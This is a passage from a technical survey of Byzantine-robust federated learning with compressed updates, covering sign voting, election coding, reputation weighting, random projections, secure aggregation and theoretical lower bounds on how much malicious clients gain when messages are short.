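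Their convergence theorem is even more demanding, because it sets the minibatch size equal to the number of rounds. A run of 10,000 rounds would need 10,000 examples per client in every round. If the minibatch size is fixed instead, p approaches one half as the gradient shrinks near a solution, and the tolerated share approaches zero. Mengoli and colleagues do not establish how much robustness voting loses in very large models.

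Backdoors are a further concern, because voting moves a parameter by a full step however narrow the majority. Suppose 96 honest clients have no preference about a parameter's direction and vote at random, while four colluders always vote plus. The result is plus about 62% of the time and minus about 30%, so the parameter drifts in the colluders' direction. Neither set of experiments tested this, because the attacks in both aimed to spoil the whole model.

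### Election coding

*Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses redundant computation to make each client's vote more reliable. As in gradient coding, the server splits the data into one part per client and gives each client several parts, some of which other clients also receive. For each coordinate, a client finds the sign of the gradient on each of its parts and sends the majority sign. The server then takes the majority across clients. If a sign from one part is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right about 65% of the time. That would raise the limit on malicious clients from 17% to 23% if clients' errors were independent, but sharing parts makes their errors less independent.

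One version assigns the parts at random. Another uses a fixed pattern, which guarantees that the result equals the majority over all parts, no matter what a given number of attackers send. This guarantee requires assigning many parts to each client. With 3 attackers among 15 clients, the paper's formula gives an average of 10.2 parts per client, compared with 7 for DRACO, the earlier method for full gradients. With 20 attackers among 101 clients, it gives about 70, compared with 41 for DRACO.

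The random version worked well with far less redundancy. Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with nine clients, three of which sent reversed signs. With two parts per client on average, the model reached 88% accuracy in 609 minutes. Plain voting took 750 minutes to reach 79% and never reached 88%. Some of this gain may come from the extra computation alone, because clients in plain voting processed half as much data per step.

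Sohn and colleagues assume that clients are trustworthy and that attackers corrupt messages in transit. The same calculation covers malicious clients if the data is clean and the server assigns it. Like gradient coding, the method therefore does not suit private data.

### What signs reveal over many rounds

A server can still look for attackers by recording how often each client agrees with the result of the vote. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives each client an initial credit of 1. After each round, the server adds the share of coordinates where the client agreed and subtracts the share where it disagreed. The credit is the weight of the client's next vote, with a minimum of zero. A client that agrees on 60% of coordinates gains 0.2 per round, while one that agrees on 40% loses its vote after five rounds. In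 a test on CIFAR-10 with 31 honest clients, five attackers made unweighted voting diverge but had almost no effect on weighted voting.

*SignSGD with Federated Defense* (Park and Lee, 2024) also uses the attackers' votes. The server estimates each client's error rate q from its past disagreements with the result and weights its vote by ln((1 − q)/q). A client with q = 0.4 has a weight of about 0.41, and one with q = 0.6 about −0.41, so the server counts the second client's votes in reverse. A client that reliably sends the wrong sign is then as informative as an honest one. Park and Lee prove that the convergence rate does not depend on the number of attackers as long as honest clients outnumber them. However, their attackers flip signs with a fixed probability and cannot see honest clients' data.

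Both methods measure each client's agreement with the result of the vote, which may be wrong. If attackers win the early votes, honest clients look malicious. Colluders who see the honest votes can also get a nearly perfect record by voting the wrong way only where that decides the result, and with the majority everywhere else. They would then get more weight than honest clients.

Signs can also expose an attack that keeps magnitudes ordinary, such as A Little Is Enough. If honest values average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, shifting that average by −0.5 gives −0.4, which is an ordinary size but has the wrong sign. Doing this across many coordinates produces an unusual number of minus signs. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses such sign statistics in a filter called SignGuard. But SignGuard receives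 full gradients and also checks their magnitudes and similarity, which a one-bit server cannot do in the same way.

### When honest clients have different data

Suppose three honest clients have gradients of +1, +1 and −10 in some coordinate. The vote is positive by two to one, but the mean is −8/3, so the model moves the wrong way. Only one of the three honest clients agrees with the sign of the mean, so p is 1/3 and voting fails even without attackers. If the third client were malicious, ignoring the size of its −10 would be right. The server receives the same three signs in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the third client is honest.

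*Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019) makes the general point that multiplying one client's loss by a positive number can move the minimum of the average loss anywhere between the clients' own minima, but never changes the signs of that client's gradient. No method of counting plain signs can correct for this, including election coding, which only protects the result of the majority vote.

*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that with an odd number of clients, the majority sign is the sign of the median gradient. In one example, three clients have the losses (x − 1)²/2, (x − 2)²/2 and (x − 10)²/2. Voting settles near x = 2, the median of the three clients' optima, but the average loss is lowest at x = 13/3. The paper also proves that the gradient of the average loss need not shrink to zero under voting.

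As a remedy, they have clients add symmetric random noise before taking signs. As the noise grows, the expected median approaches the mean. However, Chen and colleagues warn that the noise also spreads out the honest values, which may make voting more vulnerable to attackers.

### Randomised signs

Jin and colleagues have each client choose the sign it sends at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of its gradient. A client with gradient g in some coordinate sends plus with probability (b + g)/(2b) and minus otherwise, where b is at least as large as the magnitude of any client's gradient there. In the example with +1, +1 and −10, setting b = 10 gives probabilities of 55%, 55% and zero. The vote is positive only if the first two clients both send plus, which happens about 30% of the time, so it is now right about 70% of the time.

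But the vote is easier to attack. If one malicious client joins and always sends plus, the result is positive 30% of the time, negative 20% and tied otherwise. Jin and colleagues' condition allows at most |Σg|/b attackers in a coordinate, where Σg is the sum of the honest gradients. In this example the limit is 0.8, so the condition doesn't allow even one attacker. The limit also falls as gradients shrink during training, unless b shrinks with them.

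On MNIST, with 31 honest clients that each held two of the ten digits, four attackers reduced accuracy from 70% to 47% with plain voting and from 92% to 84% with randomised signs. These results use the best value of b in every round, which a real server would not know.

Error feedback on the server can remove the remaining bias when every participant is honest. With three attackers, though, it lowered accuracy in one of Jin and colleagues' tests, possibly because the server carried wrong votes into later rounds.

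### PRoBit+

Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, keep the randomised signs but replace the vote. Their algorithm, PRoBit+, applies them to the change in each client's model after local training. If N of M clients send plus, the server estimates the average update as

b(2N − M)/M.

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the received bits most probable under their statistical model. It is also unbiased, so in the three-client example its average is the true mean, −8/3. But its mean squared error is 22, about three times the square of that mean. This error falls in proportion to 1/M as the number of clients, M, grows.

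One malicious client can shift the estimate by at most 2b/M, so a malicious share a can shift it by at most 2ab on average. This limit holds whatever the attackers send, but it depends on the largest honest update, not the typical one. If the average honest update is a tenth of b, attackers can reverse the estimate's expected direction once they make up more than one in 11 clients. The condition on p gives the same threshold, because each honest sign is right 55% of the time on average. A larger b makes the bits more random, which improves privacy but lets attackers shift the estimate further.

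Lan and colleagues tested PRoBit+ with a small network on Fashion-MNIST (100 clients) and with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (50 clients). Clients held different mixes of classes, and 10% were malicious. The table shows final accuracy in per cent. The geometric median used full-precision updates, which take 32 times as many bits.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST: PRoBit+ | Majority vote | Geometric median | CIFAR-10: PRoBit+ | Majority vote | Geometric median |
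|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78.2 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 57.7 | 10.5 | 63.1 |
| Sign flipping | 66.3 | 67.1 | 85.1 | 51.1 | 15.7 | 64.2 |
| Zero gradient | 42.0 | 42.3 | 76.1 | 49.0 | 19.9 | 64.0 |
| Copying one honest client | 67.7 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 56.7 | 10.7 | 63.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, PRoBit+ was slightly worse than voting under two of the four attacks. Its large lead on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of resistance to attackers, because voting failed to converge there even without attackers. The step size may explain much of that failure. Voting moved every parameter by 0.01 each round, while PRoBit+, with b fixed at 0.01, moved a parameter that far only if all clients sent the same bit.

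Lan and colleagues also propose adjusting b during training, using one-bit reports in which clients say whether their loss has risen or fallen. They switched this adjustment off in the attack tests because malicious clients could send false reports.

The geometric median beat PRoBit+ in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 34 percentage points. A later section covers the lower bounds for few-bit messages, which partly determine how much of such a gap a better one-bit method could close.

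## Random projections that preserve distances between updates

A one-bit message discards the magnitude of every coordinate, so the server can no longer measure how far apart two updates are. Krum, the geometric median and nearest-neighbour mixing all rely on those distances. A random projection reduces the number of coordinates in each update while nearly preserving the distances between updates.

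Each client multiplies its update g by the same random matrix R, generated from a shared seed, and sends the resulting sketch Rg, which has k numbers. The difference between two sketches is R(g₁ − g₂), the sketch of the difference between the updates, so clients with identical updates send identical sketches. If each client drew its own matrix, their sketches would be unrelated.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

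If every entry of R is +1/√k or −1/√k at random, the squared length of the sketch Rv is an unbiased estimate of ‖v‖². This estimate is a sum of k random terms, and its relative error has a standard deviation of at most √(2/k), however many entries v has.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to a whole set of vectors. For any n vectors and any distortion ε between 0 and 1, some projection to k dimensions keeps every squared distance between them within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

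k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For 100 updates and 20% distortion, the formula gives 18.4/0.0173, or about 1,060 dimensions. This doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, the sketch takes about 4 kilobytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for the update. Doubling the number of updates raises the number of dimensions only to about 1,220, but halving the distortion raises it to about 3,950.

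The lemma guarantees only that a suitable matrix exists. The same calculation gives about 1,590 dimensions for a 99% chance that a randomly drawn matrix preserves all 4,950 distances between 100 updates.

A shared projection defeats the earlier attack on Krum, in which the honest clients all held g and independent Rand-k masks hid colluders who sent −8g. The honest sketches are then identical, while a sketch of −8g lies at a squared distance of about 81‖g‖² from them.

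### When clients send only the sketch

Clients can send sketches instead of their updates. The server aggregates the sketches and multiplies the result by the transpose of R to get back to d coordinates. The rebuilt vector is right on average, but Shestakov and colleagues calculate that its noise for a random-sign matrix is (d − 1)/k · ‖g‖², about the same as for Rand-k. This noise occurs even though the sketches preserve distances between updates. All clients share it, so it does not help an attacker blend in.

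Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar (2025), in *FED-DPROC*, a paper they later retitled *Beyond Trade-offs*, call a compressor robust-compatible if compressing, aggregating and decompressing still gives a robust rule under the original measure of robustness. Their framework, Fed-DPRoC, accepts any such compressor and adds differential privacy. They test one version of it, RobAJoL, which uses a random projection:

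1. Each client clips the gradient of every example in its minibatch, averages them and adds Gaussian noise for privacy.
2. It updates its momentum with the result.
3. It projects the momentum to k numbers and sends them.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the sketches.
5. The server multiplies the result by the transpose of R and updates the model.

The choice of projection matrix affects how much storage is needed. Shestakov and colleagues estimate that dense Gaussian matrices for ResNet-18 need about 37 terabytes, even when each layer has its own matrix and the projection only halves the size of the update. Two small matrices per layer, one for the rows and one for the columns, need only 70 megabytes. RobAJoL uses a count sketch, which consists of ten tables of random signed sums like those in FetchSGD. Hash functions determine each coordinate's cell and sign, so nobody has to store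 a matrix.

### How the projection changes κ

Let m̄ be the average honest momentum. Xia and colleagues derive a new robustness coefficient,

κ′ = (1 + ε)⁴κ + ‖RᵀRm̄ − m̄‖² / spread.

The first term is the original coefficient, slightly enlarged by distortion. The second is the reconstruction error divided by the spread of the honest updates. On average, this error is at most τα‖m̄‖², where τ is a constant between 1 and 3.

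This κ′ varies with the honest clients' updates, unlike the original κ, because its second term grows without limit as those updates become more similar. If the updates are identical, their spread is zero but the rebuilding error remains, so no finite κ′ satisfies the definition. The method is better described as adding a separate error of order α‖m̄‖², which does not depend on the attackers.

The first term is also too small. The proof assumes that R multiplies the squared length of any vector by at most (1 + ε)², but the lemma guarantees this only for a limited set of vectors chosen in advance. In a count sketch, each of the d columns of R has squared length 1. These squared lengths sum to d and R has rank at most k, so R must multiply the squared length of some vector by at least d/k = α. At α = 10 and ε = 0.2, the proof allows a factor of at most 1.44, but the largest factor is at least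 10. Shestakov and colleagues' general bound for random projections also grows in proportion to α.

With this correction, the first term is of order ακ, the same as with a shared Rand-k mask in a single round. The projection has the advantage of nearly preserving distances between updates in every round, whereas distances measured through a mask depend on which coordinates the mask includes.

### Privacy noise and results

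The clients add privacy noise before projecting, so the projection cannot weaken the privacy guarantee or remove the noise. In Xia and colleagues' convergence bound, the noise slows training, especially when κ is large, but does not raise the final error.

The RobAJoL experiments used small networks and 15 clients, three of them malicious. Every robust rule included nearest-neighbour mixing. Two of the attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, are designed against distance-based rules. The colluders send updates that are as far as possible from the honest average while staying about as close to the honest updates as those are to each other. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the trimmed mean, except in the first row, which shows plain averaging without attackers.

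| Attack | Projection, α = 10 | Projection, α = 50 | Top-k, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| Label flipping | 59.6 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| A Little Is Enough | 63.8 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Sign flipping | 60.7 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| Min-Max | 62.2 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Min-Sum | 56.1 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| Fall of Empires | 62.4 | 60.0 | 57.2 |

Raising α from 10 to 50 reduced performance by about 2 points without attackers and by between 2 and 3.5 points with them, so stronger compression made the attacks only slightly more effective. The projection also beat Top-k in every row, but it already led by 4 points without any attack. Xia and colleagues describe no error feedback for Top-k, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

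The CIFAR-10 runs used so little privacy noise that the guarantee is meaningless in practice. Their privacy budget was above 300, so changing one training example could multiply the probability of an outcome by e³⁰⁰. Some Fashion-MNIST runs used a budget of 4.5, which limits the factor to about 90. The extra noise lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 75.8% without attackers, and from 83.6% to 60.3% with the trimmed mean under label flipping. Under the Min-Sum attack, however, the accuracy gap between training with and without attackers narrowed from 8 points to 1.

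### When the sketch only screens clients

The server can also use sketches to decide which clients to trust and then apply the full updates from those clients. This avoids the error introduced by rebuilding updates from sketches, but the server needs the full updates, so clients usually save no bandwidth.

*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses projected dimensionality reduction (PDR) to save the server time. Clients upload full gradients, which the server projects with a random matrix. The server applies a distance-based rule to the shorter projected gradients to give each client a weight, then takes the weighted average of the original gradients. With n clients, Krum normally compares about n²/2 pairs of vectors of length d. With PDR, the server reads each full gradient a fixed number of times and compares only the projected ones.

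PDR's theory requires more dimensions than the lemma does. The weights depend on the projection, so preserving the distances between individual gradients is not enough. The projection has to preserve the length of every possible weighted combination of them. Zuo and colleagues' sufficient condition is

k ≥ (18/ε²)(n + 2 ln(2/δ)),

where δ is the chance of failure in one round. For 100 clients, 20% distortion and a 1% chance of failure, k is about 50,000, still tiny compared with 7 billion. The bound on the aggregation error then rises by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is 1.5.

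The experiments used 50 clients and k = 4,096. With these values and a 1% chance of failure per round, the condition guarantees only that distortion is at most about 52%, and the error bound roughly triples. The table shows the best accuracy during training and the server's aggregation time on Tiny-ImageNet, with 30% of clients using the A Little Is Enough attack.

| Rule | Accuracy, full gradients | Accuracy, PDR | Time, full gradients | Time, PDR |
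|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 31.6% | 29.6% | 8.7 s | 0.17 s |
| Bulyan | 49.7% | 42.7% | 9.1 s | 0.22 s |
| Geometric median | 54.2% | 54.1% | 2.9 s | 0.24 s |

The geometric median lost almost nothing. Bulyan lost 7 points, and about 5 under two other attacks with the same share of attackers. This may be because Bulyan normally ends with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which a single weight per client cannot reproduce. Zuo and colleagues exclude purely coordinate-wise rules from PDR because a projection mixes the coordinates. RobAJoL can use the trimmed mean because its server trims the sketches and rebuilds an update from the result.

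### Comparing hashes

*LSHFed* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces each sketch to bits. Trainers add random masks to their full gradients for privacy and upload them to aggregators. Each aggregator adds up one group's gradients and removes the total mask. It then computes the dot products of every column of every weight matrix in the group's gradient with r fixed vectors, and keeps only their signs. It sends these bits to a trusted verifier, which counts how many differ from the bits it accepted in the previous round. The group with the fewest differences supplies the next global update.

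Each random vector defines a plane, and the corresponding bit records which side of it a column lies on. Two columns at an angle θ fall on different sides with probability θ/π, so the share of differing bits estimates the angle between them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the bits took up as little as 0.07% as much space as a full gradient. This reduces traffic between the aggregators and the verifier, but the trainers still upload full gradients.

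Angles don't measure length, so a trainer that multiplies its honest gradient by 1,000 gives its group an enormous update with an ordinary direction. Cheng and colleagues tested attackers that flipped labels or sent Gaussian noise, but not this attack. With half of the trainers malicious, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of normal in most tests, but fell from 88% to 85% in a test with 100 nodes.

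In the main tests, each round used two aggregators and only five trainers, chosen from ten candidates. If five of the ten candidates are malicious and the chosen trainers are randomly split into groups of two and three, both groups contain at least one malicious trainer about 70% of the time. In those rounds, the hash can't be used to select a clean group because there isn't one. Much of the protection must therefore come from something else, probably the reputation scores that make suspicious trainers less likely to be chosen. The method also assumes that aggregators report their hashes honestly.

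### If a client knows the projection

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee covers vectors chosen independently of the matrix, but an attacker who knows the matrix can choose a vector that it maps to zero. In the background example, a projection with sign rows (+, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, −) turned the toy update (5, −3, 1, 1) into the sums 4 and 8. The update (105, −3, −99, 1) gives the same sums. A projection from d to k dimensions leaves at least d − k independent directions in which a client can hide changes of any size.

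An attacker who knows the matrix before uploading can use this to defeat screening. The sketch looks ordinary, so the server accepts the client and applies the full update, including the hidden part. PDR avoids this because the server draws the matrix after the uploads arrive. Zuo and colleagues say that the server can redraw the matrix each round to resist adaptive attacks. Redrawing should be required, since a client that learned a fixed matrix could exploit it in every later round.

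LSHFed is vulnerable to a malicious trainer that knows the vectors behind the hash. Cheng and colleagues argue that these vectors can safely be public, but their argument concerns only privacy. Such a trainer can add to each column of its gradient anything perpendicular to all r vectors. The addition changes no dot product, so it leaves the group's hash unchanged, whatever the other trainers send.

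*Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) presents SketchGuard, an algorithm for networks without a central server. Clients exchange sketches first and fetch full models only from neighbours whose sketches they accept, which saves bandwidth because rejected neighbours never send their models. Each client must commit to its model before the round's random seed exists, so it cannot design the model around the projection. After fetching a model, the receiver checks its exact distance and bans the sender if the model does not match the sketch. An attacker whose sketch is wrongly accepted therefore wastes some traffic, but the distance check still rejects the bad model.

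When clients send only the sketch, a malicious client cannot hide an extra component from the server's check, because the server builds the update from the same k numbers that it checks. RobAJoL's clients have to know the matrix to compute their sketches, but a malicious client could send any k numbers even without knowing it. The problem arises with honest clients if the matrix stays the same. After the first round, the model depends on the matrix and so do the honest gradients, which breaks the lemma's assumption that the vectors are independent of the matrix. A fixed matrix would also confine all training to the same k directions. Xia and colleagues do not specify whether clients draw a new matrix each round.

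Shestakov and colleagues do cover a fully informed attacker. Their algorithm, Grad-BANT, also sends only sketches, and it draws a new matrix after each model update, so honest gradients cannot depend on it. Attackers may choose their messages after seeing the matrix and all the honest messages. If u is the vector rebuilt from a client's message, the server gives the client the score

⟨∇L₀, u⟩ − (Lγ/2)‖u‖²,

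where L₀ is the loss on the server's trusted data, L limits how fast its gradient changes and γ is the step size. The server can compute this score exactly for the vector it would apply, so an attacker cannot exploit the projection's distortion. A positive score guarantees that a step along −u lowers the trusted loss. The cost is that the server needs trusted data that represents the honest clients well, and any mismatch adds to the final error. The largest safe step also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α.

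### Secure aggregation and integer updates

Secure aggregation conflicts with robust aggregation because it hides individual updates from the server, while robust aggregation compares them. As a compromise, FedREP reveals the averages of small groups of updates. Other protocols let the server learn the lengths of updates or the distances between them, but not any individual update.

Clients in these protocols first convert their updates to integers. A random mask hides a number completely only if every masked value is equally likely, which is impossible over all real numbers. Rounding errors would also keep floating-point masks from cancelling exactly. Clients therefore do arithmetic modulo a large number q, where values wrap around like hours on a clock. With q = 17, suppose two clients hold 5 and −3 and add the masks 9 and −9. They send 14 and 5 (−12 modulo 17), which reveal nothing individually.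 The sum is 19, or 2 modulo 17, which is the correct total.

Stochastic quantisation produces the integers without adding bias, but these messages are still large. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) uses μ = 1,024 levels, which would fit in 10 bits, but its condition for preventing sums and squared distances from wrapping around is q ≥ 2d(n − f)²μ². With n = 40 clients, f = 10 of them Byzantine, and d = 7 billion parameters, each number takes 64 bits, twice as many as in an ordinary update.

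### Checking distances without seeing updates

Egger and Bitar build on secret sharing. Each client hides its update g in a polynomial,

g + xr₁ + x²r₂ + … + xᶻr_z,

where the r's are random vectors. It sends every other client the polynomial's value at a different point x. Any z clients together learn nothing about g. To measure the distance between two updates, each client subtracts the two shares it holds, computes the squared length of the difference and adds a random term that vanishes at x = 0. The results are points on a new polynomial whose value at x = 0 is the squared distance. The server can recover it even if f clients send false results.

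Each distance is a single number, but the shares are as long as the updates. In BREA, an earlier protocol of this kind, each client sends a full-length share to every other client. With 40 clients, 7 billion parameters and 64 bits per number, each client sends about 2.2 terabytes per round. Egger and Bitar's protocol adds nearest-neighbour mixing, and its overhead grows with n² instead of n.

Their remedy is to share a few numbers in place of the gradient. All clients use the same random directions, and each measures how its loss changes along them. These measurements approximate a random projection of the gradient. With 64 directions, the shares in the BREA example would take about 20 kilobytes per client. CYBER-0, covered in a later section, also uses this approach.

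Egger and Bitar tested 64 directions on logistic regression for MNIST, where the full gradient has 7,840 numbers. Ten of the 40 clients were Byzantine, and the clients held very different data. With Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing, the best accuracy under the Fall of Empires attack was 55.1% with 64 directions and 52.2% with full gradients. Under sign flipping, it was 59.3% and 61.5%, respectively. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

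Encryption offers another route. Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, use two servers that must not collude. The first receives the masked gradient g + r and the second knows the mask r. They need the length of g, which they get from

‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2⟨g + r, r⟩.

Only the last term requires information from both servers. The second server sends the encrypted mask, and the first multiplies each encrypted entry by the matching entry of g + r and adds up the results without decrypting anything. Each multiplication needs a modular exponentiation, which takes about 2.9 milliseconds, so ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters would take about nine hours per client per round.

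Projection can shorten this computation. It is linear, so R(g + r) = Rg + Rr, and the first server can project a masked gradient without being able to read it. Keeping one dimension in 10,000 leaves 1,120 encrypted multiplications, which take about three seconds. Top-k would not work because the server cannot identify a gradient's largest coordinates while it is masked.

Qin and colleagues measured a 25- to 35-fold reduction in total computation and a 17-fold reduction in traffic between the servers. The traffic reduction is much smaller than the compression ratio because one full-length vector must still pass between the servers each round. Clients save nothing because they upload every coordinate at 64 bits. The servers weight each update by its similarity to a gradient from trusted data and rescale it to that gradient's length. In tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs,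 accuracy remained stable when up to 40% of clients were malicious.

The servers draw the projection once and keep it throughout training because the second server encrypts the projected masks in advance. They estimate a gradient's length from its sketch but apply the full gradient. A client that learned the projection matrix could therefore add a very large hidden component to its gradient without changing the estimated length, as long as the component did not point against the trusted gradient. Qin and colleagues do not analyse this attack, although their threat model allows one server to collude with curious clients, who may also be malicious.

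## How much an attacker gains when clients send fewer bits

A better algorithm might close the gap between one-bit and full-precision methods under attack, or some loss of robustness might be unavoidable. Theorists have studied this question in problems simpler than training, where they can prove a lower bound on any algorithm's error.

### Estimating a distribution from short messages

Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, consider n users who each hold one sample, such as the word they just typed, from an unknown distribution over k possible values. In this section, k is the number of values, not the number of coordinates a client sends. Each user sends one message of ℓ bits, and the server estimates the probability of every value. Users can encode their samples using shared random numbers. The adversary sees those numbers and all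 the messages, then picks a share γ of the users and rewrites their messages.

The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the estimated probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1. If users send their samples in full, the best possible error is of order √(k/n) + γ. With ℓ bits, where 2^ℓ is at most k, it is of order

√(k/n) · √(k/2^ℓ) + γ√(k/2^ℓ),

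up to logarithmic factors. The first term is sampling error, which remains even if everyone is honest, and the second is the damage from manipulation. Short messages multiply both by √(k/2^ℓ), but adding users shrinks only the first.

The table shows the second term for k = 1,024 and γ = 1%, ignoring constants. The last column gives the share of attackers at which this term reaches 100% and the estimate becomes useless.

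| Bits per user | Error from 1% attackers | Share that ruins the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (full sample) | 1% | 100% |
| 8 | 2% | 50% |
| 6 | 4% | 25% |
| 4 | 8% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 23% | 4.4% |

In this example, sampling error is larger than the error that attackers add until there are about 10 million users, regardless of message length. In a small system, short messages therefore do harm mainly by increasing sampling error.

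A scheme based on random hashing reaches the bound. The shared random numbers sort the k values into 2^ℓ groups, differently for each user, and each user sends the number of the group that contains their sample. For each value, the server counts the users whose group included it and subtracts the count expected by chance. At 2 bits, every message counts towards about 256 of the 1,024 values, so one false message distorts many counts. The random grouping stops attackers from all adding to the counts of the same values. If they could choose their own groups, they could multiply their effect by about 256 instead of 16.

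### Why a few changed messages are enough

The proof that no scheme can do much better uses pairs of distributions that differ a lot but produce nearly the same messages. For example, with k = 1,024 and one-bit messages, the first distribution makes all values equally likely. In the second, the values form 512 pairs, and in each pair a coin toss decides which value becomes about 45% more likely and which becomes about 45% less likely. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 23%.

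Suppose a user's bit tells the server whether its sample lies in a set that contains one value from every pair. In the first case, half the bits are 1. In the second case, 512 small gains and losses with random signs mostly cancel, so the share of 1s typically moves by only about one percentage point. An adversary who rewrites about 1% of the messages can bring the share back to half, and the server then cannot tell the two cases apart. Rewriting about 1% of the messages is still enough to hide the difference when each user has a different set.

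The general argument uses the earth-mover distance, which is the smallest average number of messages one must change to turn one random collection of messages into the other. Acharya and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most γn/2, no server can reliably distinguish the two distributions. The number of changes varies from run to run, and an average of γn/2 means that the adversary's budget of γn is enough at least half the time. For paired distributions a total variation distance x apart, ℓ-bit messages have an earth-mover distance of at most 2nx√(2^ℓ/k). Setting this equal to γn/2 gives

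x = (γ/4)√(k/2^ℓ).

At 2 bits and γ = 1%, x is 4%, but the last step of the proof guarantees an estimation error of only about 0.2%. The table therefore indicates how fast the damage grows as messages get shorter, but gives a poor estimate of its size.

### Privacy noise has a similar effect

In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) had already found the same weakness in messages that users randomise for privacy. In the simplest scheme, a user holds +1 or −1 and sends the true value with probability (1 + ε)/2, where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the message is true 55% of the time. The server divides the average message by 0.1 to estimate the true average, which multiplies the effect of each message by ten. If 1% of users switch their messages from −1 to +1, the estimate rises by 0.2 instead of 0.02. PRoBit+, the one-bit method described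 earlier, amplifies messages in the same way when it multiplies them by b.

For a distribution over k values, the error from manipulation is of order γ√k/ε, up to logarithmic factors. In this proof, the attacker causes that much error by corrupting users at random, without looking at the honest messages.

The attacker's gain depends on being free to send any message. Attackers who lie about their data but encode it honestly can shift the distribution by only γ. Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing honest encoding, for example through software attestation, in which a device proves which program it is running. *On robustness and local differential privacy* (Li, Berrett and Yu, 2022) studies contamination of the data itself, and its general lower bound separates the error due to contamination from the error due to privacy.

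### When the best short message is fragile

Short messages cost much less when the server only has to decide between two known distributions. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2023), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, prove that one-bit messages then raise the number of users needed by at most a logarithmic factor. However, the best message for clean data can fail under slight contamination. Here is a version of their example in round numbers:

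| Distribution | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46.8% | 53.0% | 0.2% |
| B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

If each user sends a single bit, the most informative one is whether the sample is value 3, because one such sample rules out B. But an attacker who replaces that 0.2% of the samples removes all the evidence, since every user then sends the same bit under both distributions. Sending whether the sample is value 1 requires about twice as many users when the data is clean, but it still works under the attack because changing even 1% of the samples cannot close the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the distributions.

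Pensia and colleagues also show how to choose a message with contamination in mind. This again requires at most a logarithmic factor more users than robust testing on full samples. Short messages can therefore be robust, but a designer who considers only honest data may choose a fragile one. Designers of gradient compressors could make the same mistake, since they usually minimise the error on honest updates.

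### From distributions to gradients

The penalty of √(k/2^ℓ) does not apply directly to gradients, where error is usually measured by Euclidean length. Cheu and colleagues analyse a one-bit protocol for vectors of length at most 1. Shared random numbers give each client a random direction, and the client sends the sign of its gradient's component along that direction, randomised for privacy. The server multiplies each direction by its sign, adds the results and rescales the sum. The attackers' contribution is of order γ/ε, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the gradient's number of coordinates d. Attackers can choose only their signs. If they could also choose their directions, they could all choose the same one and increase their contribution by a factor of about √d.

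The sampling error of this protocol is of order √(d/n)/ε. With 7 billion parameters, 100 clients and ε = 1, it is more than 8,000 times the largest allowed gradient. The main obstacle here is the lack of bits rather than the attackers, and better encoding would not solve it. *Privacy Amplification via Compression* (2023) cites a proof that any unbiased compressor with b bits per client has a mean squared error of order d/(nb), even without privacy or attackers.

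*Robust Mean Estimation under Quantization* (Abdalla and Chen, 2026) contains the result closest to compressed training under attack. Abdalla and Chen describe their study as the first of its kind. Clients send randomised signs, as in PRoBit+, with λ in place of b. In one dimension, attackers can again shift the server's estimate by at most 2γλ.

This limit depends on λ, which must cover almost the whole range of honest values, while the error at full precision depends on how much those values vary. If the data follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, λ is 10σ, and 1% of the bits are false, the limit is 0.2σ, compared with about 0.02σ at full precision, ignoring constants.

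Most of that loss is avoidable. Abdalla and Chen let about √n · ln n of the n clients send full-precision numbers, which the server uses to find the centre and range of the data. The other clients then send one-bit signs relative to that centre. This reduces the attackers' contribution to about 0.02σ in the example. With a million clients, about 14,000 send full-precision numbers, and the average message is 1.4 bits. The bound assumes that attackers alter only the one-bit messages. If they can also corrupt data before quantisation, the server has to pick the full-precision clients at random.

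With d coordinates and a fraction γ of clients malicious, averaging the signs lets attackers shift the estimate by about γλ√d. A more elaborate robust estimator reduces this to about λ√γ, a tenfold improvement for 10,000 coordinates and 1% attackers. Abdalla and Chen argue that their one-dimensional scheme is optimal among those that use independent, identically distributed bits. They think other one-bit schemes are unlikely to do better, but they don't prove it.

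### Larger batches and many rounds

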